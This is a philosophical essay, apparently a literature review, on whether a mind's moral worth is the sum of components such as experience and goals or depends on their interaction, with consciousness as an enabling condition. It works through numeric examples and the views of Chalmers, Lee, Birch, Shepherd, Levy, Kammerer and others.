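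This does not show that experience and goals make constant contributions to a mind's worth. The interaction is still 10, because we calculate it from the values of whole minds. Brown has shown that a sum can represent any view about minds, including views on which independence is false.

His additivity would have more force if we also assumed, as some philosophers do, that a proposition and its denial must have opposite values, so that if one is worth 5 the other is worth −5. Together with additivity, this implies that the values of the four minds sum to zero. We can make them do so by subtracting the average from each, which turns 10, 0, 0 and 0 into 7.5, −2.5, −2.5 and −2.5. Brown suggests that the change may not matter, because the differences between the cases stay the same. But it does seem to matter for moral worth, since a mind with neither experience nor goals should be worth zero,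 not −2.5, so it would be better to reject the extra assumption.

### Complete and incomplete parts

Brown thinks additivity is a significant claim only when some of the parts are complete, meaning that they can exist on their own. A bicycle pedal is complete because we can take it off the bicycle, and so are the two halves of a painting, because we can cut them apart. If the painting is good because its halves contrast, neither half has that contrast on its own, so it would be implausible to insist that the halves must contain all the value of the whole.

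A property such as redness is incomplete because it always comes in some particular shade. Brown doubts that the value of something incomplete ever matters in practice. If someone asks whether you want it to be true that you either win the lottery or are killed, you will want to know which. The values of complete cases are also enough for decisions under uncertainty. For example, on the both-required view, if a being has a probability *p* of being conscious, giving it goals raises its expected worth by 10*p*, and we can calculate this without knowing what goals are worth in themselves.

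Valence is clearly incomplete, because it requires experience. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, discusses an example where such incompleteness matters. John is pleased at Mary's pain. Suppose this state is worth −10 overall and John's being pleased is worth 5. On Moore's reading, the state must then have a value of −15 as a whole, in addition to the value of its parts. Mary's pain can't account for the −15, since John may be wrong to think that she is suffering. But Zimmerman doubts that malicious pleasure is an organic unity, partly because a state may be too unspecific to have a value. If "John is pleased" has no value until we know what he is pleased about, there is no value of 5 for the rest of the state to outweigh.

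Memory is harder to classify. A conscious recollection is an experience, but information can be stored without any experience, as in the mind with neither experience nor goals. Whether agency is complete depends on the dispute about zombies. If a being can pursue goals without experience, its agency presumably still requires some way of representing the world. If Wilcox is right that every agent is sentient, agency always requires experience.

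These answers treat the components as working parts of a mind, like the pedals of a bicycle. Brown's framework gives another answer if we treat them as facts about a mind. The fact that a mind has goals is never the whole truth about it, because the mind must also either have experience or lack it. In that sense agency is incomplete, even if there could be zombies, which have goals but no experience.

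The claim that moral worth is additive means different things depending on whether a mind's components are separable parts or only facts about it. Suppose engineers could separate a mind's unconscious planning system from its capacity for experience and keep both running. We could then ask whether the original mind was worth the sum of the two resulting minds. On the view that moral worth requires both components, the answer is no. If the components are only facts about a mind, we can't learn what each is worth by separating them this way, so we can only compare whole minds that differ in some respect.

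### Addition as a rule for describing values

Schwarz accepts that addition is compatible with any values for complete cases, but still defends it as a "regulative structural constraint". He treats additivity as a rule for describing what we value, so if the values on our list don't add up, we should revise the list. For example, he likes riding his bike and listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once. He concludes that he must also care about being able to focus on what he is doing. In the Kantian example, the missing value is getting what one deserves.

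Schwarz thinks the underlying requirement is that components be separable. On the view that moral worth requires both experience and goals, neither is separable, so by his rule they cannot be the right list of components.

The quickest repair is to add "having both" as a further item. On the both-required view, this item would be worth 10, and experience and goals would each be worth nothing. In the opening example, it would be worth 3, on top of the 4 for experience and the 3 for goals. But Moore assigns these same amounts to the mind as a whole. Moore and Schwarz could therefore agree about the worth of every mind and differ only over whether to call the extra amount the value of a feature or of a combination.

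If no better list is available, Schwarz is willing to treat each complete case as a single bearer of value. The sum then has one term, and there are no separate components to value. He expects this to be rare, because most systems of value can be broken down further.

A more serious objection is that Brown's method doesn't explain why a mind matters. On the both-required view, the method implies that a mind with both components is worth 10 because it is not any of the three other kinds of mind, and each of these three facts is worth 10/3. But we calculated the 10/3 from the 10, so it cannot explain the 10. Brown accepts this. He defends only the claim that the values add up to the correct total, and he considers it very implausible that the smallest parts explain the value of the whole, since they contain the least information.

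Schwarz can't give up explanation so easily, since he starts from the idea that things are good because of their good features. He needs features that we have some reason to care about besides the fact that they make the sum work. Unlike the feature of not being a goals-only mind, desert meets this condition, because people can resent undeserved good fortune without ever having tried to add the value of virtue to the value of happiness.

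Conscious caring, the feature proposed earlier for the both-required view, comes closer to meeting the condition. DeGrazia and Roelofs argue that something like it matters by asking what it takes to have interests, and their arguments do not depend on making the components' values add up to the right total.

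## Is consciousness one component, or a condition for the others to have value?

Conscious caring merges experience and goals into a single feature. We could instead keep the two separate and explain their interaction by treating consciousness as an enabling condition, a feature that lets other features have value whether or not it has value itself. If consciousness is an enabling condition for goals, a zombie's goals are worth nothing, even if the same goals would be worth a great deal in a human.

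### Achievements nobody experiences

In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) discusses two thought experiments that together suggest consciousness is a condition for other things to have value. In one, which Kriegel adapts from Charles Siewert, God offers you astonishing success if you give up all future experience. Kriegel thinks the success would have no value for you. He would be indifferent between accepting the offer and being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. The other is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you all the experiences of a wonderful life, but none of your achievements would be real. Most philosophers are reluctant to enter it.

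An achievement without experience seems worth nothing to the person, and the experience without the achievement seems worth little, yet the two together are worth a lot. If they are worth 0, 2 and 10 respectively, the interaction is 10 − 2 − 0 = 8. Kriegel's explanation is that experience somehow unlocks the value stored in an achievement, though he admits this is hard to make sense of.

Levy doubts that we can learn much about value from the intuition about God's offer. The Greeks of Homer's time considered heroic glory the greatest good a person could strive for, and they might have accepted the offer for their own sake. He concedes that they may also have valued consciousness, but less than glory.

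Chalmers reaches a position like Kriegel's by elimination. He wants to explain why only conscious beings have welfare, if that is true. Hedonism would explain it, but he rejects hedonism because of the experience machine. Another explanation is that only conscious beings can have desires, knowledge or friends, but this depends on disputed claims in the philosophy of mind. He speculates instead that consciousness enables the value of desire satisfaction, knowledge and friendship, because things are meaningful only to a conscious being. These goods may still have value beyond that of consciousness itself.

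### Adding, enabling and raising

Consciousness could affect a mind's worth in three main ways. It could have value of its own that adds to the value of goals. It could have no value of its own but be necessary for goals to have any. Or it could have value of its own and also raise the value of goals, either from nothing or from a smaller amount. These possibilities match four of the five invented views described earlier.

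| Role of consciousness | Matching view | Experience alone | Goals add, without experience | Goals add, with experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It only adds its own value | Additive | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It has no value, but goals need it | Both required | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| It has value, and goals need it | Goals count only in a conscious mind | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| It has value, and goals count for more with it | Each counts alone, and more in company | 4 | 3 | 6 |

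Chalmers's proposal fits the third row if bare experience has some value, as he is inclined to think, and the second row if it has none. He also allows that zombies might have a partial kind of welfare that means nothing to them. That possibility would fit the last row.

An enabling condition rules out full independence but allows a more limited kind. Suppose a mind's worth is

*v* = *e* × (*a* + *b* + *c*)

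where *e* is 1 for a conscious mind and 0 for any other, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the values of its agency, its capacity for pleasure and its memory. Among conscious minds, each of these three components contributes a fixed amount, and we can add them up. Independence fails only when we compare conscious minds with unconscious ones.

### Lee's phenomenal theory

In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee gives consciousness a similar role in a theory of welfare. On his phenomenal theory, consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, so all and only beings with the capacity for consciousness have welfare levels. People keep this capacity in dreamless sleep. Lee doubts that consciousness is itself good for anyone, and on his view other things determine how well a welfare subject fares.

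He argues that this explains the ethical significance of consciousness better than its rivals do. Few philosophers accept the rival view that consciousness is good in itself for whoever has it, and many who think consciousness matters don't accept it. Another view is that consciousness matters because pleasure and other welfare goods require it. But most or all welfare goods also require a being to consist of atoms, which nobody thinks is ethically significant. The same objection applies to the claim that consciousness matters because it is necessary for being a welfare subject, since atoms are necessary for that too. Its being sufficient doesn't explain its significance either, because being an exact duplicate of Lee is also sufficient and has no special significance.

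If goals are worthless without consciousness, they are presumably worthless without atoms too. Anyone who calls consciousness an enabling condition therefore has to explain what it does beyond being necessary.

Lee offers further support for the theory. It explains why people stop being welfare subjects when they die, since death, as usually defined, includes losing the capacity for consciousness. Philosophers who identify a person with a body can't explain this by saying that the dead no longer exist, because the body may survive. The theory also predicts that people who doubt whether embryos or simple organisms are conscious will doubt whether they have welfare, and that people will argue more about eating animals than about eating plants. Finally, it fits the questions we use the concept of welfare to ask, since it makes sense to ask whether a person's life is worth living, but not whether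 a houseplant's is, or whether you are doing better than a company like McDonald's.

Two of Lee's reasons are more theoretical. First, he wants a single explanation of what makes something a welfare subject, because a list of unrelated properties would leave unclear why they belong together. Second, he observes that consciousness concerns how things feel for a subject and welfare concerns how good things are for a subject, so perhaps only a subject of experience can be a subject of welfare.

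Some of this evidence is weak. People who believe that consciousness matters would argue more about eating animals than plants even if that belief were false. The question about McDonald's may sound odd because a company is so unlike a person. It is less odd to ask whether a zombie with friends and ambitions is doing well.

Lee imagines Zero, a creature that can experience only grey and cannot have desires, knowledge or any other welfare good. Critics might deny that Zero is a welfare subject. Lee replies that Zero has a welfare level of zero, just as a photon has a charge of zero, whereas the number three has no charge at all. Zero can never be better or worse off, but he points out that the same is true of a creature whose only possible experience is one particular pleasure, and that creature clearly has welfare.

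Others might say that plants are welfare subjects, because sunlight is good for them. Lee replies that revenue is good for a corporation in a similar sense, and that livers and beehives can also do well or badly. Restricting welfare to organisms would still count bacteria as welfare subjects, and it would exclude a conscious machine that felt pain. Another objection is that slander can harm the dead. Lee thinks that if it harms anyone, it harms the person who used to be alive, and that person was conscious.

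The difference between a welfare level of zero and no level affects the arithmetic. Lee holds that we should include Zero in average welfare, but not beings without a level. If a world contains one person with a welfare level of 10, adding Zero lowers the average to 5, while adding a zombie leaves it at 10. So if the numbers for the four minds measured welfare, the entries for the two unconscious minds should be blank, and we could not calculate an interaction. Goals might then add a constant amount to the welfare of every being that has a welfare level. Moral worth is different, because something that doesn't matter can have a worth of zero.

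Lee also argues that his theory leaves open what is good for a welfare subject. Someone could consistently hold that satisfied desires are the only welfare good, that thermostats have desires, and that only conscious beings benefit when their desires are satisfied. Lee rejects this combination but compares its structure to that of weight. Mass determines an object's weight, but an object free of gravity has mass but no weight.

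He also raises, without endorsing, a stricter principle that something can be good for a being only if it affects whatever makes that being a welfare subject. Given his theory, this would mean that achieving a goal does nothing for a being's welfare unless it affects the being's experience. Agency would then have no separate value for its possessor, even in a conscious mind.

### Interests that register in experience

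A mind can have both experience and goals without any connection between them, like the being that sees brightness while an unconscious system makes its plans. Birch (2022) proposes that a connection between them matters through his higher priority principle, under which interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve higher moral priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious.

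Birch wants to reconcile two intuitions. A Vulcan's interests seem to matter, but an experience of slight brightness does not seem enough to give an animal's interests extra priority. He suggests that the Vulcan consciously registers whether its projects succeed or fail, and can do so without valence because it is a rational agent that endorses its goals. Simpler animals need pleasure and pain, which Birch compares to a currency. Beings that can reflect may also come to value pleasure for its own sake, as some people value money.

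He doubts that unconscious registration would be enough. In one experiment he describes, larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones even when the researchers presented the amounts subliminally, which suggests the brain can represent value unconsciously. But a reinforcement learning algorithm, a program that learns from rewards, also represents value, and most people don't think this gives it interests that matter. The same issue arises in a 2021 study by Crook, in which octopuses injected with acetic acid groomed the injured spot and came to avoid the chamber where they received the injection. They apparently represented the injury as bad, but a sceptic can still ask whether they felt it.

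Birch leaves open how much higher the priority is. Conscious interests might have lexical priority, so that no number of unconscious interests could outweigh them. Alternatively, there might be a finite "consciousness multiplier". If it were 100, 101 unconscious interests would outweigh one equally strong conscious interest.

If consciousness is a finite multiplier, it has a role that is missing from the table, since it could raise the value of goals without having value of its own. Suppose an interest of strength *s* has a weight of *s* if it is unconscious and *ms* if it registers in experience. Strength and consciousness then don't contribute additively, because extra strength adds *m* times as much weight when the interest is conscious. As with intensity and duration, logarithms would turn the product into a sum that preserves the ranking, but not if unconscious interests have no weight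 at all, which Birch also allows.

Birch does not explain why conscious registration should matter so much. He allows that it may be ethical bedrock, with no deeper explanation.

### Presence and acquaintance

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd has explored what such an explanation might be. In earlier work, he argued that conscious events are present to their subject in a way that unconscious events are not. He held that a mental state has value for its own sake if and only if it is conscious and has some affective aspect. Presence is therefore necessary for this value but not sufficient.

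Vulcans have no affect, so anyone who thinks they matter must identify something else that consciousness provides. One possibility is acquaintance, meaning direct contact with things, which many philosophers think experience gives us. Chalmers suggests, as an optional addition to his proposal, that consciousness makes things meaningful by acquainting us with them.

Shepherd considers acquaintance the best available explanation of why Vulcans would matter, but he sees problems with it. Acquaintance has little value by itself, since feeling a slight breeze seems neither good nor bad, so it presumably matters only when it puts us in contact with something valuable. But many philosophers think we are acquainted only with our own experiences. The philosopher Matt Duncan proposes that we are acquainted with a thing only if we cannot doubt that it exists. We can doubt that a sunset or a friend exists.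 The valuable things whose existence we cannot doubt may be too few to make a Vulcan's life matter as much as a human's.

### The zombie Vulcan

Even if acquaintance puts a being in contact with valuable things, other kinds of contact may matter too. Shepherd thinks a zombie could know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice is noble, and plan accordingly. Levy notes that Shepherd has become more sympathetic to the idea that such contact gives a being moral standing without consciousness.

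Roelofs resists extending empathy to zombies because a zombie claims to feel things that it doesn't feel. Shepherd answers with a zombie version of a Vulcan, which has no such delusions. It asks us to consider only its desires, values and plans, all of which the conscious Vulcan has too. Shepherd sees no good reason why we would owe empathy to one and not the other. Someone could insist that consciousness and agency matter only together, but Shepherd finds this both-required view ad hoc.

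Defenders of the view could follow Birch and say that explanation has to stop somewhere. That is true, but someone who values agency without consciousness can say the same, and we are left with conflicting intuitions about zombies.

A more promising reply is that the condition has independent support. A condition is ad hoc if the only reason to accept it is that it gives the desired verdict. Consciousness as an enabling condition would also explain why success without experience seems worthless to Kriegel and why welfare ends at death, and it would apply to friendship and knowledge as well as to goals. This answers the charge that the condition is ad hoc, but it won't persuade people who think zombies have welfare, since they will reject some of the same evidence.

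A defender could also borrow an idea from Gwen Bradford, although she doubts that welfare requires consciousness. She suggests that consciousness unifies an achievement with the person by bringing it into their experience, which makes it more valuable for them. Levy objects that access consciousness could unify them, because it makes information available throughout the mind whether or not the person feels anything. He makes the same objection to her example of a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but cannot find out whether they do. The prisoner would be better off if he were aware of their flourishing, but he lacks only information, which a zombie could have.

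Another reply is that the zombie Vulcan doesn't share the conscious Vulcan's goals and knowledge. Smithies argues that thought has to be rational, that rationality depends on critical reflection, and that reflection requires conscious introspection. Shepherd replies that an unconscious system could monitor its own states in a way that works just as introspection does, and that unconscious beliefs seem to play rational roles in people. If Smithies is right, the zombie Vulcan is impossible, so we can't make the comparison we would need to find out what agency is worth without experience.

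A defender could also compromise by granting that the zombie Vulcan matters somewhat and that its goals would matter more if it were conscious. No one would then have to explain how two worthless things combine into something valuable, but the defender would have to give up the claim that goals need consciousness to have any value.

### Differences between species

Levy gives consciousness a smaller role. He criticises Kriegel, Siewert and Diane O'Leary, who think that consciousness makes a being irreplaceable or inviolable, so that we may not sacrifice it just because others would benefit more. Consciousness is almost certainly widespread among vertebrates. If every conscious being has this protection, mice have it as fully as people do, and we may not trap a few mice to save grain that many people depend on.

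Levy thinks that, other things being equal, we should save a human before a mouse, but he points out that we don't know that human experience is richer. Bats echolocate, platypuses sense electric fields, and mantis shrimps have between 12 and 16 kinds of photoreceptor, compared with three in humans. Animals' feelings may also be more intense than ours. Levy suspects that his own experience is less vivid than other people's, so if richer experience made someone matter more, he might matter less than they do. Something other than experience must therefore explain why the human matters more than the mouse.

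This is a good argument against treating consciousness as the only source of moral worth, but it doesn't count against the enabling view. Suppose worth is *e* × *g*, where *e* is 1 for any conscious being and 0 for anything else, and *g* measures agency. If *g* is 1 for a mouse and 20 for a person, the person has 20 times the mouse's worth, although both are conscious. A zombie's agency would still be worth nothing, because its *e* is 0.

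Levy needs a further argument to show that cognition matters without experience, so he examines what consciousness is supposed to contribute. Kriegel and O'Leary appeal to the privacy of experience, but Levy replies that an access-conscious thought about giraffes is just as private. Siewert thinks that we make our words our own by experiencing our endorsement of them. Levy responds by imagining Donald, whose phenomenal consciousness comes and goes, and who makes a racist remark that he stands behind. We would hold Donald responsible without asking whether he felt anything at that moment. Levy had similarly argued in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* (2020) that mental states without phenomenal properties can do much to ground moral standing.

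Levy is tempted to say that consciousness and cognition make independent contributions. In the additive pattern, we might then credit experience with 1 and goals with 6. His examples of privacy and responsibility support the claim that cognition contributes something without experience. They don't show that cognition contributes the same amount when experience is present, which additivity also requires.

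### When no fact settles whether a being is conscious

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance. He thinks philosophers treat it as a "magic bullet" that determines which creatures have a higher status, although they disagree about what it is. His argument assumes materialism, the view that minds are made up entirely of ordinary physical processes. Since experience doesn't seem physical when we introspect, he thinks a materialist must say either that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist or that it is quite different from how it seems.

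If phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, it cannot give anyone moral status. *Defending Sentientism* replies that this argument misrepresents philosophers such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, who call phenomenal consciousness an illusion. They accept that people suffer but deny that suffering is what many philosophers take it to be.

If phenomenal consciousness does exist, Kammerer has an argument from indeterminacy, which Dung sets out roughly as follows:

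1. For many beings, no fact settles whether they are conscious.
2. If so, and if moral status depends on consciousness, then for many beings no fact settles whether they have moral status.
3. But moral status is not indeterminate in so many cases.

Kammerer concludes that moral status does not depend on consciousness. He argues that "consciousness" must refer to whatever physical process accompanies our introspective reports, and that this can leave it indeterminate whether a creature is conscious. Suppose the process is the broadcasting of information across the brain. A rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical, and nothing settles whether it is similar enough. Natural categories don't settle the question either, because the word might refer to broadcasting in general or to the particular neural process that carries it out in humans. A machine could have broadcasting without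 that neural process. Kammerer rejects the idea that moral status is indeterminate in the same way, because we could then settle how to treat many creatures only by an arbitrary choice about how to use a word.

Dung replies that the first premise depends on one version of materialism, on which our concept of consciousness tells us very little about its physical nature. On another version, we already think of consciousness partly in terms of what it does. These ideas can help determine what "consciousness" refers to, just as the idea of a clear liquid that freezes at 0°C helps determine that "water" refers to H₂O. Some borderline cases would remain, but Dung thinks morality has those anyway. If you ought to give $10 a month to charity but need not give $1 million, there is no exact cent at which the obligation ends. He adds that if materialism is true, any other basis for moral status would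 have borderline cases too.

Kammerer would base animal ethics on desires, which also have borderline cases. If desires matter and experience makes no difference, goals might be worth 7 with or without experience. Agency would then have independent value. The interaction between agency and experience would be zero, but only because experience would contribute nothing and so would no longer be a component.

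Indeterminacy about consciousness also affects the both-required view more than the additive view. Suppose an octopus clearly has goals, but no fact settles whether it is conscious. On the both-required view, its goals contribute either 0 or 10, and no fact settles which. On the additive view, its goals contribute 3 whether or not it is conscious, and only its total worth is indeterminate, at either 3 or 7. This makes the additive view more convenient, though not more likely to be true.

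Kammerer's other argument is that if introspection misleads us about what consciousness is, we should not trust it about what consciousness is worth. Our belief that pain is bad, which seems obvious when we attend to pain, would then be as open to doubt as other moral beliefs that once seemed right, such as the ancient Greek belief that slavery was acceptable.

Dung answers that introspection wrongly makes experience seem non-physical but is reliable about other things, such as whether a person is in pain. The judgment that a pain is bad doesn't assume either that pain is physical or that it isn't, so he sees no reason to distrust it. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, rejects this defence and maintains that consciousness probably lacks the significance Dung gives it.

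Even if Dung is right, agency could still add the same amount of moral worth to every mind, add more to conscious minds, or add none to unconscious ones. We cannot choose between these possibilities by introspection, because nobody can introspect a mind that has goals but no experience.

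## Does value shrink gradually or disappear when components are removed?

The arguments so far mostly assume that consciousness is a single feature that a mind either has or lacks. But consciousness may depend on many capacities, such as attention, memory and awareness of one's own states. If so, each capacity might add some worth by itself, or some might add nothing unless others are present.

### Tables and machines

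In a discussion with Rob Bensinger in the comments on Bensinger's post *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021) on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett compares consciousness to being a table. Each feature of a table contributes some "tableness", but no single feature can make something a table or prevent it from being one. A hydrogen atom, by contrast, is so simple that it stops being hydrogen if it loses one of its properties. Barnett suspects that consciousness is more like a table. He is mainly arguing against the idea that self-reflection alone determines whether an animal is conscious.

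Bensinger thinks consciousness is like a Rube Goldberg machine, absurdly complicated and badly designed. We could remove some of its parts without breaking it, but it needs many of the others to work at all.

If beings matter more the more conscious they are, Barnett's picture implies that moral worth shrinks a little with each feature we remove, while Bensinger's implies that it may shrink for a while and then vanish when we remove an essential part.

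Bensinger also infers that fewer beings matter than we might otherwise think. The more specific parts a machine needs, the fewer other things will happen to have them all. Suppose consciousness requires ten parts, and an animal has an 80% chance of having each one, independently of the rest. On average it would have eight of the ten, which would make it fairly conscious on Barnett's model, but its chance of having all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Related animals tend to share whole sets of parts, so the true chance could be much higher. Bensinger gives chickens roughly a 10% to 40% chance of having the kind of mind that matters.

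He thinks the gradual view is tempting mainly because we know so little. Someone obsessed with piston steam engines but ignorant of how they work might come to see every machine as a steam engine to some degree, because she would not be picturing the parts that have to fit together.

Complexity alone doesn't support Bensinger's conclusion, however. A forest is complex, but it can survive the loss of any one tree. His inference requires many of the parts to be essential, which Barnett doubts. Barnett points out that people can't agree on what consciousness does, or even what the word refers to, so it seems unlike an engine with a known function. He adds that the more precisely a theory defined consciousness, the more he would expect to care about things the theory left out. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, imagines a successful theory as a long list of processes that each occur almost everywhere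 to at least a tiny degree, but is much less sure that the right combinations of them, which Bensinger's machine needs, occur as widely.

Bensinger formulated another argument for Barnett's side, which Barnett found fairly compelling. Human values are complex, but perhaps only because they form a long list of fairly simple items, such as symmetry, birdsong and the pleasure of winning a game. Evolution worked without a concept of consciousness, so it is unlikely to have made us value such an intricate mechanism. We are more likely to value something simpler, which more animals would have.

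Bensinger answers that our values can refer to a thing without describing it. Evolution gave us simple clues for recognising minds like ours, but we care about the minds themselves, not the clues. This explains how we could value a mechanism we don't understand, but not how closely another mind must resemble ours to count. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, raised that problem in the same discussion. If someone points at a piston steam engine and says they love "that thing", they might mean that particular engine, all piston steam engines, all engines, or machines in general.

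Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* describes a debate on a similar question between Tomasik and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser thinks a system has no consciousness at all unless certain features interact in the right way. Tomasik thinks various features each contribute to how conscious a system is, and that everything, even an electron, has at least a trace of consciousness. Muehlhauser objects, by analogy, that someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel even slightly fond of sea slugs.

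Open Philanthropy's notes suggest that the two might agree in practice if Tomasik's weights fell steeply enough and he treated the smallest as zero. But rounding a tiny weight down to zero is harmless only when few things have that weight. The universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons, so if each had 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's moral weight, together they would have as much as ten billion people.

### Fragile values

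Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) concerns human values and the future they might shape, not the parts of a single mind, so it gives Bensinger less support than it might seem to. Yudkowsky imagines a powerful agent that shares almost all human values but has no equivalent of boredom, so it replays one ideal experience until the end of time. Another agent cares about the feeling of discovery or love but not about discovering or loving anything real. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks each of these futures would be worth almost nothing, but that not every missing value would be so disastrous.

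*Complexity of value*, an Alignment Forum entry, distinguishes the claim that value is fragile from the claim that our values are complicated. It illustrates fragility with the example of dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and holds that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

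If a future's worth were a sum of scores that never fell below zero, losing novelty would leave the other scores intact. Yudkowsky's view therefore involves strong interactions among the components. But this doesn't show that a mind's worth involves them too. A person who never got bored would surely still matter. The damage in Yudkowsky's first example comes from what the agent does to the future, and an agent can do terrible things without mattering less.

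### Stripping a mind down

In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik borrows a thought experiment from Chalmers in which scientists replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. The person thinks and behaves as before and could not tell the difference from the inside, so Tomasik concludes that the new brain matters as much as the old one. The experiment changes what the mind is made of but leaves all its capacities in place, so we can't use it to work out what any of them is worth.

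Tomasik imagines removing capacities from a human brain. Without language, the brain would still have moral value. We could go on removing seemingly unimportant capacities until we were left with something like a rock, which has almost none. Tomasik finds no step at which moral value disappears all at once, so he concludes that the value of a human brain must combine many smaller components. He adds that these components may interact and that we need not value each one independently.

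A gradual decline in value doesn't show that a mind's components contribute independently, because value can decline just as gradually when they interact. Suppose a mind has ten capacities, each of which doubles its worth, and a mind with none is worth 1. With all ten, it is worth 1,024. As we remove capacities, its worth falls to 512, then 256, and so on. Each removal halves what is left, so no step stands out. Yet the worth a capacity adds depends on how many others are present. If language is one of the ten, removing it first lowers the mind's worth by 512, while removing it last lowers it by only 1.

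The order of removal can also hide an essential part. Suppose a mind worth 10 has three optional parts worth 2 each and one essential part, without which it is worth nothing. If we remove the optional parts first, its worth falls to 8, 6 and 4 before it drops to 0. If we remove the essential part first, its worth drops from 10 to 0 at once. A mind that loses language keeps some of its worth, so language is not essential, but Bensinger already allows that some parts are not.

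Tomasik also gives an example that favours interaction. A short computer program can check whether its "mood" variable is happy or sad, then smile or cry accordingly. In a minimal sense the program reflects on its own state, but Tomasik thinks this matters far less than a person reflecting on an emotion. He attributes the difference to everything else going on in the person, which together forms a more significant whole.

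Elsewhere in the essay, Tomasik uses a simple sum to illustrate how people might judge whether something is conscious. With his made-up weights, being intelligent adds 1 to a thing's score, having eyes adds 0.7, and being able to scream adds 0.5. A doll with eyes and a recorded scream would then score 1.2, more than a being that was only intelligent. The sum may fairly describe our first reactions, but Tomasik thinks we shouldn't care about lifelike dolls. To measure moral worth, the sum would need at least one feature that the others depend on.

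### Very little feeling and none at all

Chalmers uses a gradual change to argue that Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain, matter as much as humans do. He imagines humans whose feelings are only ever very faintly pleasant or unpleasant, and asks anyone who denies that Vulcans matter how much these people matter. Chalmers considers two answers:

- **They matter about as much as anyone else.** Then the tiny difference between faint feelings and none makes a huge moral difference, which seems hard to explain.
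- **They matter only a fraction as much.** Then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter much less than people with a wide one, which Chalmers finds monstrous.

We can test this argument by letting *x* stand for the range of a being's feelings, from 1 for an ordinary human to 0 for a Vulcan, while the rest of its mind stays the same. The table shows the being's moral worth under four invented rules. Under the threshold rule, a being with any feeling has a worth of 10.

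| Range of feeling, *x* | Sum: 5 + 5*x* | Product: 10*x* | Threshold | Steep curve: 10*x* / (*x* + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 5.05 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a mind's worth is the sum or the product of its components, it shrinks gradually as one component is gradually reduced. When that component reaches zero, the product is also zero, while the sum keeps the value of the other components. Whether worth declines gradually is therefore a separate question from whether any remains.

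Chalmers's second objection counts against adding the components as well as multiplying them. If they are added, a Vulcan has half the worth of an ordinary human, and a person with very faint feelings has hardly more than the Vulcan. Anyone who finds this monstrous must deny that a wider range of feeling makes a person matter more, even if they think feeling is only one of several components.

Chalmers's first objection applies to the threshold rule. It depends on worth varying continuously, so that a small enough change in feeling never makes a large difference. Chalmers must also assume that worth never changes much faster than feeling does, because the steep curve is continuous, yet worth falls from 5 to 0 as *x* goes from 0.01 to 0.

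Defenders of affective sentientism can reject both assumptions. Feeling may work like the spark that starts an engine, where a weak spark can do as well as a strong one but the engine won't start without any. They still need to explain why feeling would work this way, and they can appeal to Smithies's view that only beings capable of pleasure have welfare. People with very faint feelings can still be slightly pleased about their children or their work, while Vulcans can't be pleased about anything.

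This makes zero a natural place for the threshold, whereas one at, say, 0.3 would be much harder to defend. But Chalmers's question still has some force, because if a person could feel nothing except one barely noticeable pleasure in chocolate, it would be strange for their whole moral worth to depend on it. Smithies could reply that the pleasure determines only whether the person matters, not how much welfare they have at stake. But if almost nothing can be good or bad for them, he still has to explain why killing them would be about as bad as killing anyone else.

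The argument is also a problem for the view that consciousness is necessary for moral status, which Chalmers finds attractive. Imagine a series of Vulcans with the same goals and behaviour, each with fainter and rarer conscious thoughts than the one before, until the last is a zombie. If the last conscious Vulcan matters as much as a human and the zombie doesn't matter at all, a tiny difference in consciousness makes a huge moral difference. Chalmers could deny that consciousness fades in this way, or say that conscious thought is special however faint it is. A defender of affective sentientism can give the same replies about feeling.

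### Adding worthless experiences

Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024), considers a different threshold, where experience has value only once it is rich enough. Someone might agree with Lee that an experience of slight brightness is worth nothing, but think that Vulcans matter because their conscious lives are so rich. Shepherd doubts that anyone can explain why value would begin at such a threshold. We could start with brightness, then add other aspects of vision, then hearing, touch and conscious thought. If none of these is worth anything, it isn't clear why adding a few more would make the whole valuable.

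The objection is strongest if a mind's value is the sum of its components' values, since any number of zeros sums to zero. If value comes from interactions between components instead, it can grow gradually even though each component is worthless alone. Suppose value depends on how experiences connect, as when we hear a voice and see who is speaking, and each connected pair of kinds of experience is worth 1. One kind alone is worth 0. If every kind connects with every other, two kinds are worth 1, three are worth 3, and ten are worth 45.

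This shows only that such a view is possible, and Shepherd wants a reason to believe it. The first reason he considers is that rich experience involves sophisticated thinking. But zombies seem capable of sophisticated thinking too, so people who value a Vulcan's rich experience may be mistaking the value of its thinking for the value of its experience. The second reason is that some experiences are beautiful or fascinating even without pleasure.

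Shepherd tests the second idea by imagining a small piece of lab-grown brain tissue that resembles the visual cortex, with simple eyes attached. This mind receives vivid and varied images but does nothing else. He thinks it might have aesthetic interest, but that it has no more interests of its own than a plant. If he is right, rich perception is not enough for moral status. Like the brightness case, however, this tests perception in isolation, so we can't infer from it what the same images would add to the mind of a Vulcan, who could wonder about them and act on them.

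## What do people value in a mind, and how do they combine it?

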